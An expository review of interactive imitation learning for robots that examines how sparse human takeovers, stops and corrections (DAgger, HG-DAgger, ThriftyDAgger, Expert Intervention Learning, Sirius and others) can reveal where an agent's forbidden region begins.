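# Learning What Is Forbidden from Occasional Human Corrections

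## Corrections as evidence of what an agent must not do

Robots and software agents often work under the supervision of a person who can take the controls, halt the run, reject an action or rewrite the result. Engineers would like to use records of these corrections to teach the agent a limit that it keeps to when nobody is watching. For example, a delivery robot is carrying a parcel along the third floor of an office building when it rolls down a corridor towards an open stairwell. Its supervisor, watching on a camera, presses the stop button, and the robot halts 1.2 metres from the top step with the parcel intact. The log records the time, the robot's position and speed, and the word "stop".

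An engineer would struggle to turn that line into a rule. The mistake may have been the last step, or the turn into the corridor ten seconds earlier. Perhaps 1.2 metres is too close to the stairs, or perhaps half a metre would have been fine at a lower speed. The supervisor may also have pressed the button early because they were nervous, or late because they had glanced at a phone.

The robot's policy is the rule, usually a trained neural network, by which it chooses an action in each situation. The forbidden region is the set of situations and actions it must avoid. The definition includes actions because creeping past the stairwell may be acceptable even though driving past it at full speed is not. Positive evidence consists of examples of what is allowed or correct, such as a morning of uneventful deliveries. Negative evidence is information that something is forbidden or incorrect.

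An intervention is any act by which a supervisor interrupts or changes what the agent is doing. The four kinds differ in how much they reveal about what the agent should have done instead. In a takeover, the supervisor drives the robot for a while, say back from the stairs and round by the lift, and then returns control. The drive is itself an example of better behaviour. A stop ends the run without showing a better action. In a refusal, the supervisor blocks an action the agent has proposed, such as a route past the stairwell. This identifies the bad proposal but doesn't show a better one. In an edit, the supervisor rewrites something the agent produced. If the supervisor redraws the route, the new route is the better action, though it may differ from the old one in five places of which only one mattered.

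### Copying an expert

The obvious way to teach the robot is imitation learning, in which an expert performs the task while a computer records each situation and the action the expert took. A training procedure then fits a policy that predicts the action from the situation. The policy does well in situations like those recorded, but its own actions determine which situations come next. If a small steering error puts the robot thirty centimetres nearer the wall than the expert ever drove, the recording has no example from that position, and the next error is likely to be worse.

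Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) quantify how errors compound in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*. Let ε be the probability that the policy errs in a situation from the expert's own runs, and T the number of steps in a run. If one error did not lead to others, a run would contain about Tε errors. For plain imitation the bound is T²ε, because the policy can err at any of the T steps and one error can cause errors at all the later steps. Some problems do behave this way. In an example the paper takes from Kääriäinen, a model predicts a sequence one item at a time, and each prediction becomes the input for the next. With an error rate of 1 per cent and 100 steps, the paper's formula gives about 29 expected errors, compared with one if errors did not spread.

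Their remedy, DAgger (Dataset Aggregation), has the expert label the situations that the learned policy gets into. The expert drives first, and the engineer trains a policy on the recording. Then the policy drives, and the expert supplies the action he or she would have taken in each situation. The engineer adds these pairs to the old ones and trains a new policy on the whole collection. The process repeats for several rounds, and the engineer keeps the policy that does best on a validation test. In the early rounds, the expert can drive for some of the steps so that a poor first policy does not fill the collection with situations a better one would never see.

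Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games. In the first, a simple linear controller steered a kart round a track floating in space, where the kart could fall off at any point. Extra laps by the human expert did not reduce the falls, because the laps were nearly alike and the controller learned little from them about recovering from a mistake. After 15 rounds of DAgger, each with one lap of about 1,000 data points, the kart never fell off. In Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program with full access to the game's internal state, the imitator often got stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped from well back, so its recordings contained no examples of getting unstuck.

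DAgger's guarantee bounds the extra cost of a run by uTε plus a constant. Here ε is now the error on situations the learner itself runs into, and u is the most that one wrong action can add to the cost if the expert acts from then on. If the expert can correct the mistake within a few steps, u is small and the bound grows only in proportion to T. If nobody can correct it, as when a robot has gone down the stairs, u may be as large as T, and the bound again grows with T².

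DAgger's labels also provide only positive evidence. An expert who answers "steer left" at some point in the corridor has not ruled out driving straight on, since both may have been fine.

### Why good examples leave the edge open

Suppose the expert drives the delivery route fifty times and never comes within three metres of the top step. The forbidden region may begin at 2.9 metres or at half a metre, or the expert may simply prefer the other side of the corridor. Another fifty drives of the same kind would not show which explanation is right.

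E. Mark Gold made this point precise for languages in 1967. According to the abstract in the Language Evolution and Computation Bibliography, his setting defines a language as any set of strings over some alphabet. A learner receives one item of information at a time and guesses the language after each one. It succeeds if, after some finite time, its guesses stop changing and are correct. Gold compared two ways of supplying the information. A text presents only strings in the language, in any order and each at least once. An informant presents strings and marks each one as belonging to the language or not. A learner with an informant can identify every language in the large class called context-sensitive, but no learner with a text can identify every language even in the regular class, which is far simpler and needs only a machine with a fixed, finite memory to recognise.

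*On the Limits of Language Generation* (2024) restates the problem that positive examples never contradict a learner's guess if it contains the whole true language and something extra. A limit learned by a robot can go wrong in the same way. A false permission allows something forbidden, while a false prohibition forbids something allowed. A safe demonstration inside a wrongly forbidden area immediately refutes a false prohibition, but no safe demonstration can refute a false permission.

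Johnson (2004), in *Gold's Theorem and Cognitive Science*, gives a short proof that carries over to the corridor. In the corridor version, rule 1 permits every position at least a metre from the top step, rule 2 every position at least half a metre away, rule 3 every position at least a third of a metre away, and so on without end. One final rule permits every position short of the step itself. (Positions are recorded as fractions of a metre so that they can be listed.) The learner first sees positions a metre or more from the step until it settles on rule 1. If it never does, it has failed to learn that rule. It then also sees positions down to half a metre away until it settles on rule 2, and so on. A learner that moves up the list forever never settles, although everything it sees fits the final rule. If a learner instead jumps to the final rule and stays there, it has seen only positions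 that some numbered rule permits at the time it jumps, and if that numbered rule is the true one, the learner is permanently wrong. The argument assumes nothing about how the learner works, so it applies equally to cleverer learners.

If a supervisor now marks one position, 40 centimetres from the step, as forbidden, that mark eliminates rule 3, all the numbered rules after it, and the final rule. No number of safe deliveries could have done this. Only rules 1 and 2 remain.

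It did so under generous conditions, since every rule on the list specified a distance from the step and the mark was correct. Gold's informant never errs and eventually labels every string, whereas a supervisor comments on a few moments and may misjudge them. Still, the contrast between learning with and without incorrect examples has held up in later work. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) applies Gold's framework to detecting false output from language models. It shows that the task is as hard as Gold's identification problem with correct examples alone, but always possible, at least in the limit, when labelled incorrect examples are added.

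The theorem may have limited relevance in practice. Gold's criterion requires the learner to reach exactly the right answer for any order of examples, however unhelpful, and sets no deadline. Johnson argues that it therefore settles little about children, who hear ordinary speech and need only learn something close to the language around them. (Researchers dispute whether children also get negative evidence from recasts, in which an adult repeats a faulty sentence in correct form without saying it was wrong.) A robot could likewise manage with a roughly correct boundary between permitted and forbidden actions, provided that its mistakes were to avoid permitted actions rather than take forbidden ones.

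Demonstrations can also provide negative evidence if we assume something about the demonstrator. Chou, Berenson and Ozay (2018), in *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations*, assume that the demonstrator was minimising a known quantity, such as distance travelled, and came close to the minimum. In the simplest case, where the demonstration achieves the minimum possible within the rules, any route with a lower value that the robot could physically have followed must break some unknown rule, or the demonstrator would have taken it. Their method samples these lower-value routes, divides the space into cells, and looks for a set of forbidden cells that every demonstrated route avoids and every lower-value route enters at least once. This is the stairwell problem again, because the route alone does not show where the violation occurred. The method also depends heavily on the assumption about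 the demonstrator; if the expert took a longer route to greet a colleague, it will infer a prohibition that does not exist. Even with good demonstrations, the shape of the forbidden region has to be assumed. *Learning Parametric Constraints in High Dimensions from Demonstrations* (2019), discussing a robot arm that pushes a block, calls the recovery of a constraint "very ill-posed" without such an assumption.

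### Why corrections are few

A supervisor could in principle act as the informant and judge every step. DAgger comes close to requiring this, and *Expert Intervention Learning* (Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues, 2021) describes two problems with it. The expert spends effort labelling situations that a good driver would never enter. The labels also do not move the car, so the expert gets no feel for their consequences, responds late and then over-corrects.

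So researchers turned to methods in which the expert takes over at will. One of these, HG-DAgger, trains only on the stretches that the human drives. In Spencer and colleagues' version, the expert leaves the car alone while its driving is good enough, takes over when it is not, and hands control back after the recovery. They tested it on a one-tenth-scale car that had to learn a sharp right turn. The car learned to avoid collisions consistently after 1,120 samples, of which 311, or about a minute of driving, came from the expert. Plain imitation of 24 full demonstrations never produced a policy that did so.

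That minute is spread unevenly, because the expert has less reason to intervene as the car drives better. Designers want interventions to decline. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of robot learning, counts human supervision among the costs of real trials and defines autonomy by how far a robot depends on human help, though it warns that withholding help a robot needs can undermine safety. But fewer corrections make it harder to locate the edge of a forbidden region. Once a delivery robot has begun to keep well away from a stairwell, its supervisor has no further occasion to show where the forbidden region begins, and it may remain unclear indefinitely whether the last half metre is forbidden.

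Most of the log then consists of behaviour that the supervisor could have interrupted but did not. Spencer and colleagues treat this as approval, which yields far more data than the interventions alone but assumes that the supervisor acts as soon as the car leaves the acceptable region. When they varied how readily a simulated supervisor intervened, both extremes gave poor results. A supervisor who intervened too readily kept the learner from the varied situations it would have learned from, and one who hardly ever intervened gave it almost no corrections or demonstrations.

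Anyone interpreting the stairwell log therefore has to work out how much a few corrections show about where the forbidden region begins, and how the timing of those corrections distorts the inference. The timing depends partly on the supervisor's threshold, the point at which that person decides to step in, which may lie before or beyond the edge of the forbidden region. It also depends on the intervention delay, the time between the agent's first mistake and the supervisor's act. Suppose the forbidden region begins two metres from the top step and the robot is travelling towards the step at one metre per second. A supervisor who reacts 0.8 seconds after it crosses that line stops it at 1.2 metres (ignoring the braking distance), and an engineer who writes 1.2 metres into the rule creates a false permission covering 80 centimetres of the forbidden region. Suppose instead that the region begins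 at half a metre and a nervous supervisor stops the robot at 1.2 metres. The log entry is the same, but the rule now forbids 70 centimetres of safe corridor.

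## Choosing who triggers a correction and what to record

The stairwell log doesn't record who decided that the supervisor should act, and knowing this would change how an engineer reads it. In the example, the supervisor was watching a camera and chose to press the button. The robot could instead have halted because its software classed the corridor as unfamiliar, and then called a supervisor who was busy with something else. A system is human-gated if the person decides when control changes hands, and robot-gated if the robot does. A designer has to choose between them before collecting any data, and the choice affects what an engineer can conclude from a takeover and from the hours without one.

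### The human gate

In *HG-DAgger*, Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues (2018) address a problem with the labels that DAgger collects. At every time step, DAgger in effect tosses a weighted coin to decide whether to execute the expert's action or the learner's. A driver whose steering only sometimes takes effect experiences this as lag in the controls and tends to over-correct, much as a pilot trying to steady an aircraft can make it oscillate. Drivers also tend to over-correct when their steering is only recorded as labels and never moves the car. Switching between the expert and the learner can even destabilise a vehicle that either alone would keep steady.

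HG-DAgger therefore gives the person sole control from the moment they take the wheel until they choose to hand it back. It adds only the driving from that period to DAgger's growing dataset.

Kelly and colleagues define the permitted set as the situations that the expert judges safe, and they model the expert as intervening exactly when the car leaves it. This assumes that the expert's threshold for intervening matches the edge of the forbidden region and that the expert reacts without delay. They concede in a footnote that the method does not suit tasks in which the expert cannot quickly spot danger and respond.

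The method also produces an estimate of the permitted set. Its learner is an ensemble of several neural networks trained for the same job. The networks tend to give similar commands where training data are plentiful and different ones where data are thin. The paper measures their disagreement with a number called doubt, which is calculated by finding the variance of the networks' outputs for each part of the command, here steering and speed, and taking the square root of the sum of the squared variances. For instance, variances of 0.03 and 0.04 give a doubt of 0.05.

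Whenever the expert takes the wheel, the computer logs the doubt at that moment. After training, it averages the last quarter of the entries (the last ten of 40, for example) to set the safety threshold. Any situation with doubt at or below that threshold counts as permitted. Kelly and colleagues use the late entries because they come from policies that resemble the finished one.

The learner had to weave between stationary cars on a two-lane, one-way road, with one car roughly every 30 metres in a random lane. HG-DAgger, DAgger and plain imitation all started from the same policy, trained on 10,000 of the expert's actions, and went through five more rounds of about 2,000 actions each. (HG-DAgger's last round had fewer, because by then the expert rarely had to take over.) In simulation, HG-DAgger improved faster and more steadily than the other two. DAgger became erratic in the later rounds,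 when the learner was in control more of the time, and the authors suspect that perceived lag had spoiled the labels.

To check the threshold, they started the finished policy from points on either side of it, all within the same modest range of positions, headings and speeds:

| Starting point | Collisions per km | Road departures per km | Average length of a departure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the estimated permitted set | 0.6 | 0.6 | 1.6 s |
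| Outside it | 7.5 | 12.1 | 3.7 s |

They also compared the ground the threshold marked as safe with the road that was actually free of obstacles, over 40 random layouts. The learned threshold was close to the best available on every measure they examined. A somewhat higher threshold marked dangerous ground as safe (false permissions), and a lower one marked safe ground as dangerous (false prohibitions).

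A trial on a real car, with simulated obstacles and a safety driver on board, also favoured HG-DAgger, but the evidence is weak. Over five obstacle layouts, the HG-DAgger policy had no collisions and never left the road. DAgger's policy had one collision and one road departure, and plain imitation had one collision and six departures. The reported rates imply that the DAgger and imitation policies each drove only about a kilometre, and Kelly and colleagues say the data are too few for statistical conclusions.

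The simulation result is good evidence that doubt predicts where this policy will drive badly, but weaker evidence about what is forbidden. Suppose the supervisor of the delivery robot takes over near the stairwell twenty times. The networks now have plenty of data from that stretch of corridor and begin to agree there, so doubt falls and the estimated permitted set may expand towards the top step, even though the stairs haven't moved. A policy that has learned to recover near the stairs is safer there, but an office manager who wants the robot to stay away from them altogether still doesn't have that rule.

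The threshold is the average of the logged doubts, so unless they are all equal, some fall below it. It therefore classes as permitted some of the situations in which the expert took the wheel. An engineer more worried about false permissions could set the threshold at a low percentile of the logged doubts instead, but this would produce more false prohibitions.

### Letting the machine request help

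Human-gated methods need a person to watch constantly, and one person cannot watch a warehouse full of robots. Robot-gated methods instead use a score that the robot computes to trigger corrections.

*ThriftyDAgger* (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021) uses two scores, novelty and risk. Novelty is the disagreement within an ensemble, much like doubt. Risk is one minus the estimated chance that the robot will complete its task from its current state, with later success counting for less. The paper adds risk because robots often fail in familiar situations that demand precision, such as lowering a ring over a peg, where the ensemble may agree and still be wrong.

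The supervisor chooses what fraction of time steps may trigger a request, say 1 per cent, and the software sets each threshold so that only the top 1 per cent of previously visited situations exceed it. Control returns to the robot only when its proposed action is close to the supervisor's and its risk is below the median. This test is much stricter than the one for keeping control, so takeovers last longer.

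In a simulated task of threading a ring over a peg, the ThriftyDAgger policy later succeeded without help in 73 of 100 attempts, compared with 57 for HG-DAgger and 49 for ThriftyDAgger with either score removed. ThriftyDAgger had also received more human actions in training, about 44 per successful episode, compared with 20 for HG-DAgger. On a physical cable-routing task, ThriftyDAgger succeeded in 12 of 15 attempts and HG-DAgger in 10, a difference too small to show that either method is better.

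The user study is stronger evidence for the robot gate. Ten people each supervised three simulated robots. Under the robot-gated methods, they played a card-matching game until a robot requested help. Under HG-DAgger, they watched all three robots without a game to distract them, yet the robots completed only 5.1 tasks on average, compared with 9.2 under ThriftyDAgger.

However, the budget makes it harder to locate a forbidden region from the robot's requests for help. Hoque and colleagues suggest that the budget might be lower at night, when fewer operators are available. The robot would then request help in a corridor at noon but drive through it at midnight without asking, even though the corridor had not changed. The risk score can also miss a forbidden region, because it measures the chance of finishing the task. A robot that reliably delivers its parcel through a forbidden room has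 a low risk score the whole way.

ThriftyDAgger's strict hand-back rule comes from *LazyDAgger*, an earlier method by the same group (Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues, 2021). *LazyDAgger* defines the supervisor's burden as L × C + D, where C is the number of switches of control, D is the number of actions the supervisor performs, and L is the time one switch takes, measured in actions. Each takeover involves two switches, so ten takeovers of two actions each give a burden of 20L + 20, while two takeovers of ten actions each give 4L + 20. If a switch takes as long as five actions, the burdens are 120 and 40, although the supervisor performs 20 actions in both cases.

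LazyDAgger trains a classifier to predict whether the robot's action would differ from the supervisor's by more than a set amount, and requests help when it would. While the supervisor is in control, the software compares the two actions directly instead of predicting the difference, and returns control only when the difference falls below a second, lower limit. It also adds random noise to the supervisor's commands so that the takeover covers more situations. On three simulated walking and running tasks, LazyDAgger reduced switches of control by 79, 56 and 46 per cent compared with SafeDAgger, the method it extends.

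In a physical test without further training, a two-armed robot had to smooth, align and fold a cloth. It succeeded in 8 of 10 trials with LazyDAgger's switching rule, which made 21 switches in total, and in 2 of 10 with SafeDAgger's, which made 53. Both of LazyDAgger's failures occurred because the classifier did not request help when the robot's intended action was far from what the supervisor would have done.

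Because of such errors, Cai, Peng and Zhou (2025) trained the gate on human-gated takeovers instead of uncertainty in *Robot-Gated Interactive Imitation Learning with Adaptive Intervention Mechanism*. They illustrate the mismatch between uncertainty and human judgment with two simulated drives. In one, the human intervened when a car in front turned sharply, but the ensemble's uncertainty had given no warning. In the other, the uncertainty score triggered a request for help on a curve, although the agent was by then proficient and the human saw no need to intervene.

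Their method, AIM, begins with at most two human-gated runs. It then trains a network to score the expert's actions −1 and the agent's own actions +1 where they differ substantially from the expert's. A further training step spreads these scores to the situations that led up to those actions, so that the agent can request help before it makes a mistake. The agent requests help when its action's score is in the top 5 per cent. As it learns to act like the expert, fewer of its actions get a score of +1.

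AIM's driving policy succeeded in 82 per cent of test runs, close to the expert's 84, while HG-DAgger reached 61 and ThriftyDAgger 58. All had a budget of 2,000 steps of expert involvement, but for HG-DAgger that included the steps the expert only watched, so it received about 900 steps of demonstration to AIM's 1,900. This is a fair way to measure the expert's attention, but it makes it hard to compare how much each method learns from a correction. A more serious limitation is that the experts were neural networks that intervened whenever the agent's action differed from theirs by more than a fixed amount, so AIM learned to reproduce a formula. It is an open question whether it can reproduce the judgement of a person, which can be affected by tiredness and personal preferences.

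Newer gates need less recalibration than these methods when the policy changes. *Reward-DAgger* (Li, Korkmaz and Bıyık, 2026) uses a separate pretrained model to estimate task progress from camera images and a written instruction. The gate calls a person when the estimate drops sharply or stops rising. On four simulated tasks, at its best settings, the share of failed runs in which the gate fired and the share of successful runs in which it did not fire averaged at least 96 per cent. However, steady progress through a forbidden room would not trigger this gate or one based on ThriftyDAgger's risk score.

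### Sharing the controls

A person can also correct the policy without taking full control. *BlenDAgger* (Smith, Sun and colleagues, 2026) keeps the policy running during a correction and sends the motors a weighted mixture of the policy's and the person's commands. The policy's weight falls when its command points in a different direction from the person's, when the situation is unlike its training data, and when the person pushes harder on the controller. The paper calls the method ungated because neither party ever has to give up control completely, though the person still chooses when to push.

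After five rounds of corrections on a real robot arm, the blended method's policy stowed a can in a cupboard in 70 per cent of trials, compared with 40 per cent for HG-DAgger. It scooped almonds into a bag in 50 per cent of trials, compared with 15 per cent for HG-DAgger. Two of the authors supplied those corrections. When 14 novices gave the corrections instead, blending made collection faster and its policy did better than HG-DAgger's in three of four comparisons, but the gains with both methods were smaller than when the authors gave them.

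Blending seems to help a robot acquire a skill, but it may well obscure a limit. If the delivery robot is heading for the stairs with a policy confidence of 0.9, and its supervisor nudges it aside with a fifth of the controller's full force, about 37 degrees off its course, the paper's formula gives the policy a weight of about 64 per cent. The robot then executes, and trains on, mostly the behaviour that the supervisor was objecting to. This problem arises when the policy is confidently wrong and the correction is gentle, since either a hard push or low policy confidence would have given the supervisor nearly full control.

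When Smith and colleagues executed the mixture but trained on the human's part alone, success on a simulated coffee-making task fell from 27 to 23 per cent in the third round and by more in the first two, which is a reason to train the skill on the mixture. An engineer who also wants to learn the limit can log the person's raw command too and learn the limit from it.

### What silence means under each gate

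Silence is a stretch of behaviour in which a supervisor could have intervened and did not. Under a human gate, silence from an attentive person is weak approval, because they would probably have stopped the robot if it were doing something badly wrong. But they may have been waiting to see whether it would recover, or may only intervene once it is well inside the forbidden region. Silence can also depend on who is acting. On the curve in Cai and colleagues' example, the human stayed silent partly because they trusted a proficient agent, and they might have grabbed the wheel from a beginner in the same spot.

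Methods differ in how far they treat a human's silence as approval. HG-DAgger leaves stretches without intervention out of the policy's training data, whereas Spencer and colleagues' Expert Intervention Learning treats them as acceptable behaviour. *MILE* (2025) notes that two other methods, IWR and Sirius, train the policy to copy the robot's own actions in these stretches, but weight them differently from the human's. Smith and colleagues did this in simulation, but on their real robot it made the policy worse, probably because the robot drove less well unaided there. People had let pass a good deal of behaviour that was not worth imitating, and Smith and colleagues dropped the stretches without intervention from the training data.

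Under a robot gate, a stretch without corrections shows only that a score stayed below a threshold. The participants in the ThriftyDAgger study were playing cards during such stretches, so nobody would have objected if a robot had crossed a forbidden area with low novelty and low risk. LazyDAgger's two failed cloth trials would look like approval in a log that did not record who controlled the gate. The supervisor had no real opportunity to object in these cases, so the lack of corrections is not, strictly speaking, silence. *TimelyDAgger* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) handles such runs sensibly by adjusting its robot gate's threshold only after completed takeovers.

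The meaning of a takeover's start also depends on who triggers it. Under a human gate, it marks when a person became worried enough to act, while under a robot gate it marks when a score crossed a threshold, perhaps only because the robot had never seen a red carpet before. The supervisor's next action is more informative. If they drive on exactly as the robot was about to, the request was a false alarm, and the log gains evidence that the robot's planned action was acceptable, from a person who actually considered it.

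In BlenDAgger, a lack of correction means the same thing as it does when a human decides when to intervene, provided that somebody is watching. Light pushes are harder to classify because they may be objections or just help.

The human gate is the better source for learning a limit, but most people with many robots will have to rely on the robot gate. One way to combine them is to let the robot request help by default and have a person watch a random sample of runs from start to finish. The watcher can also rate the stretches they did not correct, as the teacher does in *Correct Me if I am Wrong* (2021), to decide which of them the robot should learn from. Rating takes a little effort and removes most of the guesswork about what the watcher's silence means.

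### What a usable log holds

Most of what follows is cheap to store during a run and impossible to reconstruct afterwards.

- The agent's own steps, with the situation and the action at each one, including runs in which nobody intervened. Without them there is no pre-intervention segment to label, and no way to look for the point at which the trouble began. *Q-OIL* (2026) kept full records of eight people supervising a simulated robot, and could therefore show that progress was lower just before takeovers than elsewhere.
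- Both parties' commands during a takeover, and what the motors actually did. This lets an engineer check whether a correction was an improvement. By *Q-OIL*'s reference measure, the human's action was better than the robot's in only 52 to 70 per cent of corrections. Any added noise or blending weight belongs here too.
- The times of takeover and hand-back, and of the robot's request if it made one. Estimates of intervention delay start from these, and they need care at the edges. *I3L* (2026) describes one robot whose commands slide from the policy's to the human's over two seconds, and another that holds still after hand-back until it has a new plan. The log should mark such holding commands, because they are not the policy's choices and nobody should train on them as if they were.
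- Who triggered the takeover, with the gate's score and threshold at the time. This separates a person's judgement from a machine's request, and shows later whether a quiet stretch resulted from a change of budget.
- Whether anyone was watching, and how many other robots they had to watch. An estimate of where the forbidden region begins can give silence some weight if the supervisor was attentive, and should give it none if they were absent.
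- Which supervisor and which version of the policy were involved. Supervisors have different thresholds, and the same supervisor may be stricter with a robot they do not yet trust, so anyone correcting for early and late interventions has to be able to tell these cases apart.
- The stated reason, even if it is one word from a menu. The people in *Q-OIL* intervened when the robot was failing or merely too slow. If the delivery robot's supervisor takes over because it is dawdling by the lift, an engineer without the reason may conclude that the lift is forbidden.

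## Labelling the steps before and after a takeover

A takeover marks one moment in a log, but a training procedure needs a label for every step it learns from. Suppose the delivery robot chooses an action every half second. It drives down the corridor towards the stairwell for 15 steps, and then the supervisor takes the controls for 5 steps and steers it back. The engineer has to decide which of steps 1 to 15 were acceptable, whether the late ones were forbidden or just poor examples, and whether the robot should copy steps 16 to 20.

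HG-DAgger avoids most of this by discarding the agent's steps and copying the human's. Other methods label the pre-intervention segment, which is the agent's steps just before the takeover, but they assign it different labels. To compare them on equal terms, we assume at first that the segment is five steps long, covering steps 11 to 15.

### Expert Intervention Learning

Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues introduced Expert Intervention Learning in *Learning from Interventions* (2020). They assumed that the expert leaves the robot alone inside a "good enough" region of situations and actions, even if the expert would have acted differently, and takes over as soon as the robot leaves that region.

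The engineer uses two fractions to turn this assumption into labels. The fraction α_L is the share of the robot's steps, counting back from the takeover, that the engineer labels bad, and the earlier steps are labelled good. With α_L at one third, steps 1 to 10 are good and steps 11 to 15 are bad. The fraction α_E is the share of the expert's steps, counting forward from the takeover, that are also labelled bad, because the expert may take over in a place where the robot should never have been. With α_E at two fifths, steps 16 and 17 are bad too. The robot still learns to copy the expert's actions in these steps, since they may be the best ones available in a bad position.

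The labels become constraints on a cost function Q(s, a), which assigns a number to action a in situation s. The robot always takes the action with the lowest cost. B is a threshold:

- For a good step, Q(s, a) ≤ B.
- For a bad step, Q(s, a) > B.
- For a human step, Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′.

The value of B is arbitrary, and the experiments set it to 0. B defines an explicit permitted set, made up of the pairs with Q at or below B, which is close to what an engineer wants from the stairwell log.

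Spencer and colleagues replace the count of broken constraints, which is hard to minimize because it jumps as Q changes, with hinge penalties. A hinge penalty is zero when its constraint holds and otherwise grows in proportion to the violation. The penalty is max(0, Q − B) for a good step, max(0, B − Q) for a bad step, and the sum of max(0, Q(s, a) − Q(s, a′)) over all other actions a′ for a human step.

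If the threshold B is 0 and Q gives step 6 a value of 0.4, the penalty is 0.4, because a good step has scored above the threshold. If Q gives step 13 a value of −0.3, the penalty is 0.3, because a bad step has scored below it. If the supervisor's action at step 17 gets 0.5 and the two alternatives get 0.2 and 0.9, the penalty is again 0.3, because only the first alternative scores lower than the supervisor's action, and it does so by 0.3. The total is the penalties for good and bad steps plus λ times the penalties for human steps. With λ = 1, as in the car experiments, the total here is 1.0.

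The formulas assign no penalty to a Q that gives every action exactly the value B, even though such a Q does not distinguish good steps from bad ones. Anyone implementing the method should probably add a margin, so that good steps must score clearly below B and bad steps clearly above it.

Training proceeds in rounds, as in DAgger, and after each round the computer refits Q to all the labels collected so far. The guarantee is also similar to DAgger's. After N rounds, at least one of the policies has an expected penalty of at most ε + γ in the situations it leads to. ε is the average penalty of the best single Q chosen in hindsight, and γ, the regret, is how much worse the actual sequence of Qs did on average. The regret shrinks roughly in proportion to 1/N when the penalties are strongly convex, meaning that they curve upwards by at least some minimum amount in every direction.

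The proof requires the penalties to be convex. They are convex if Q is linear in its parameters but not if Q is a neural network, though the same update will still run on a network. The proof also takes the labels as given. If the five-step window is wrong, the guarantee still holds, but it bounds a penalty computed from the wrong labels.

The guarantee also holds with only the penalties for good and bad steps, without any human driving. This suits a supervisor who has only a stop button. The robot that halted 1.2 metres from the top stair has no steps 16 to 20, but an engineer can still label the steps that led to the halt.

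Using only the penalty for human steps amounts to HG-DAgger, and Spencer and colleagues give a small example in which this fails. In a corridor version of it, the robot reaches a junction where left leads towards the stairs and right leads to the lift. It turns left, and the supervisor then takes over and steers it back. HG-DAgger keeps only the supervisor's steering, so a policy that turns left every time and then steers back perfectly makes no errors on that data, even though the supervisor has to intervene on every run. Expert Intervention Learning labels the left turn bad if it falls within the window before the takeover.

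### What the driving tests showed

On the one-tenth-scale car, each action was one of 64 short planned paths. Q was a weighted sum of a few features of the path, such as its average curvature and its average distance from the nearest obstacle. Spencer and colleagues labelled the last 15 agent steps before each takeover, about three metres of driving, as bad. They chose 15 because the car planned 15 steps ahead, and they say those steps usually took much longer than the expert's reaction.

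HG-DAgger learned to take the sharp right turn without collisions from 223 expert samples, fewer than the 311 (about a minute of human control) that Expert Intervention Learning needed, and with half as much driving in total. The benefit of the extra labels appeared in how the finished policies drove:

| Driver | Jerkiness of steering | Mean distance from obstacles |
|---|---|---|
| Human | 0.0114 | 0.675 m |
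| Expert Intervention Learning | 0.0135 | 0.396 m |
| HG-DAgger | 0.0217 | 0.437 m |

The car weaved when trained with HG-DAgger, which Spencer and colleagues attribute to a dataset made up largely of swerving recoveries. The other method labelled the stretches without intervention as good, which gave the car smooth driving to learn from. Neither method taught the car to keep the human's distance from obstacles, and it drove slightly closer to them when its training included steps labelled as bad. The labels therefore improved the driving more clearly than they taught the car how close it could get to obstacles, at least in a test with one car, one corner and an expert whom the researchers had told to intervene consistently.

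In simulation, Expert Intervention Learning needed the fewest samples on both a straight hallway and the corner. The simulated expert was a cost function of the same form as the learner's, and it intervened at an exact threshold, so the labels were nearly as clean as possible.

The later paper adds a test with an inconsistent expert in a car-racing game. The expert was a trained neural network that often gave very different scores to situations that looked alike, so it labelled some bad situations good and some good ones bad. Expert Intervention Learning and HG-DAgger both learned faster than DAgger at first, but then levelled off. Spencer and colleagues suggest that a novice supervisor might affect the method in a similar way. That may be true, but no people took part, and a person's errors could easily follow a pattern that the network's did not, such as always being late.

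### Copying the agent's steps, or ignoring them

Engineers can also use the agent's steps without calling any of them forbidden. Mandlekar, Xu and colleagues (2020), in *Human-in-the-Loop Imitation Learning using Remote Teleoperation*, argue that discarding them is risky. A policy retrained only on the human's steps may change so much that it no longer reaches the situations the human corrected and makes new mistakes elsewhere. Their method, Intervention Weighted Regression, copies every step but draws half of each training batch from human steps and half from agent steps. In the corridor record, the 5 human steps together carry as much weight as the 15 agent steps, so each human step counts three times as much.

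They tested it on two simulated tasks with a robot arm. One operator supervised the arm as it threaded a rod through a ring, and three others supervised it as it loaded a coffee machine, all of them steering by moving a smartphone. Every method received roughly the same number of new human samples:

| Training data and method | Threading | Coffee machine |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 58.0% | 52.0% |
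| Additional full demonstrations | 76.7% | 64.9% |
| HG-DAgger | 75.3% | 69.6% |
| Intervention Weighted Regression | 87.3% | 87.5% |

The balance matters, because copying all the steps with equal weight reached only 74.7 per cent on threading. Mandlekar and colleagues also trained their method on the data collected under HG-DAgger, and it still reached 87.3 per cent on threading and 85.6 per cent on coffee. The improvement therefore came much more from how they used the data than from better data.

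The method helps a robot get through a difficult part of a task, such as lining up the rod with the ring, but it doesn't help much when there is a place the robot should avoid. Steps 11 to 15, in which the robot rolls towards the stairs, remain in the training data as behaviour to copy.

Liu, Nasiriany and colleagues (2022), in *Robot Learning on the Job*, remove those steps. Their system, Sirius, sorts the data into full demonstrations, human steps, pre-intervention steps and the agent's other steps, and gives each class a target share of the training. Human steps get half, pre-intervention steps get nothing, demonstrations keep the share they already had, and the agent's other steps get what remains. The weight of a step is its class's target share divided by its actual share of the data. If the corridor record were the whole dataset, the human steps would make up a quarter of it and get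 a weight of 2. Steps 1 to 10 would make up half and get a weight of 1, and steps 11 to 15 would get a weight of 0.

Liu and colleagues report success rates 8 per cent higher in simulation and 27 per cent higher on real robots than earlier methods. The real-robot result comes from one training run per method and 32 trials of each policy. A more useful result for labelling is that performance in simulation fell when they treated the steps before a takeover like any other agent steps. This is some evidence that those steps are, on average, worse examples than the agent's other steps. However, each task had a single operator, so the result may depend on when those people chose to step in.

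A weight of zero keeps steps 11 to 15 out of training, but it does not teach the policy that the actions in them are forbidden. What the policy does in that part of the corridor depends on what it has learned elsewhere. If most of its other data show it driving straight ahead, it may well do the same here.

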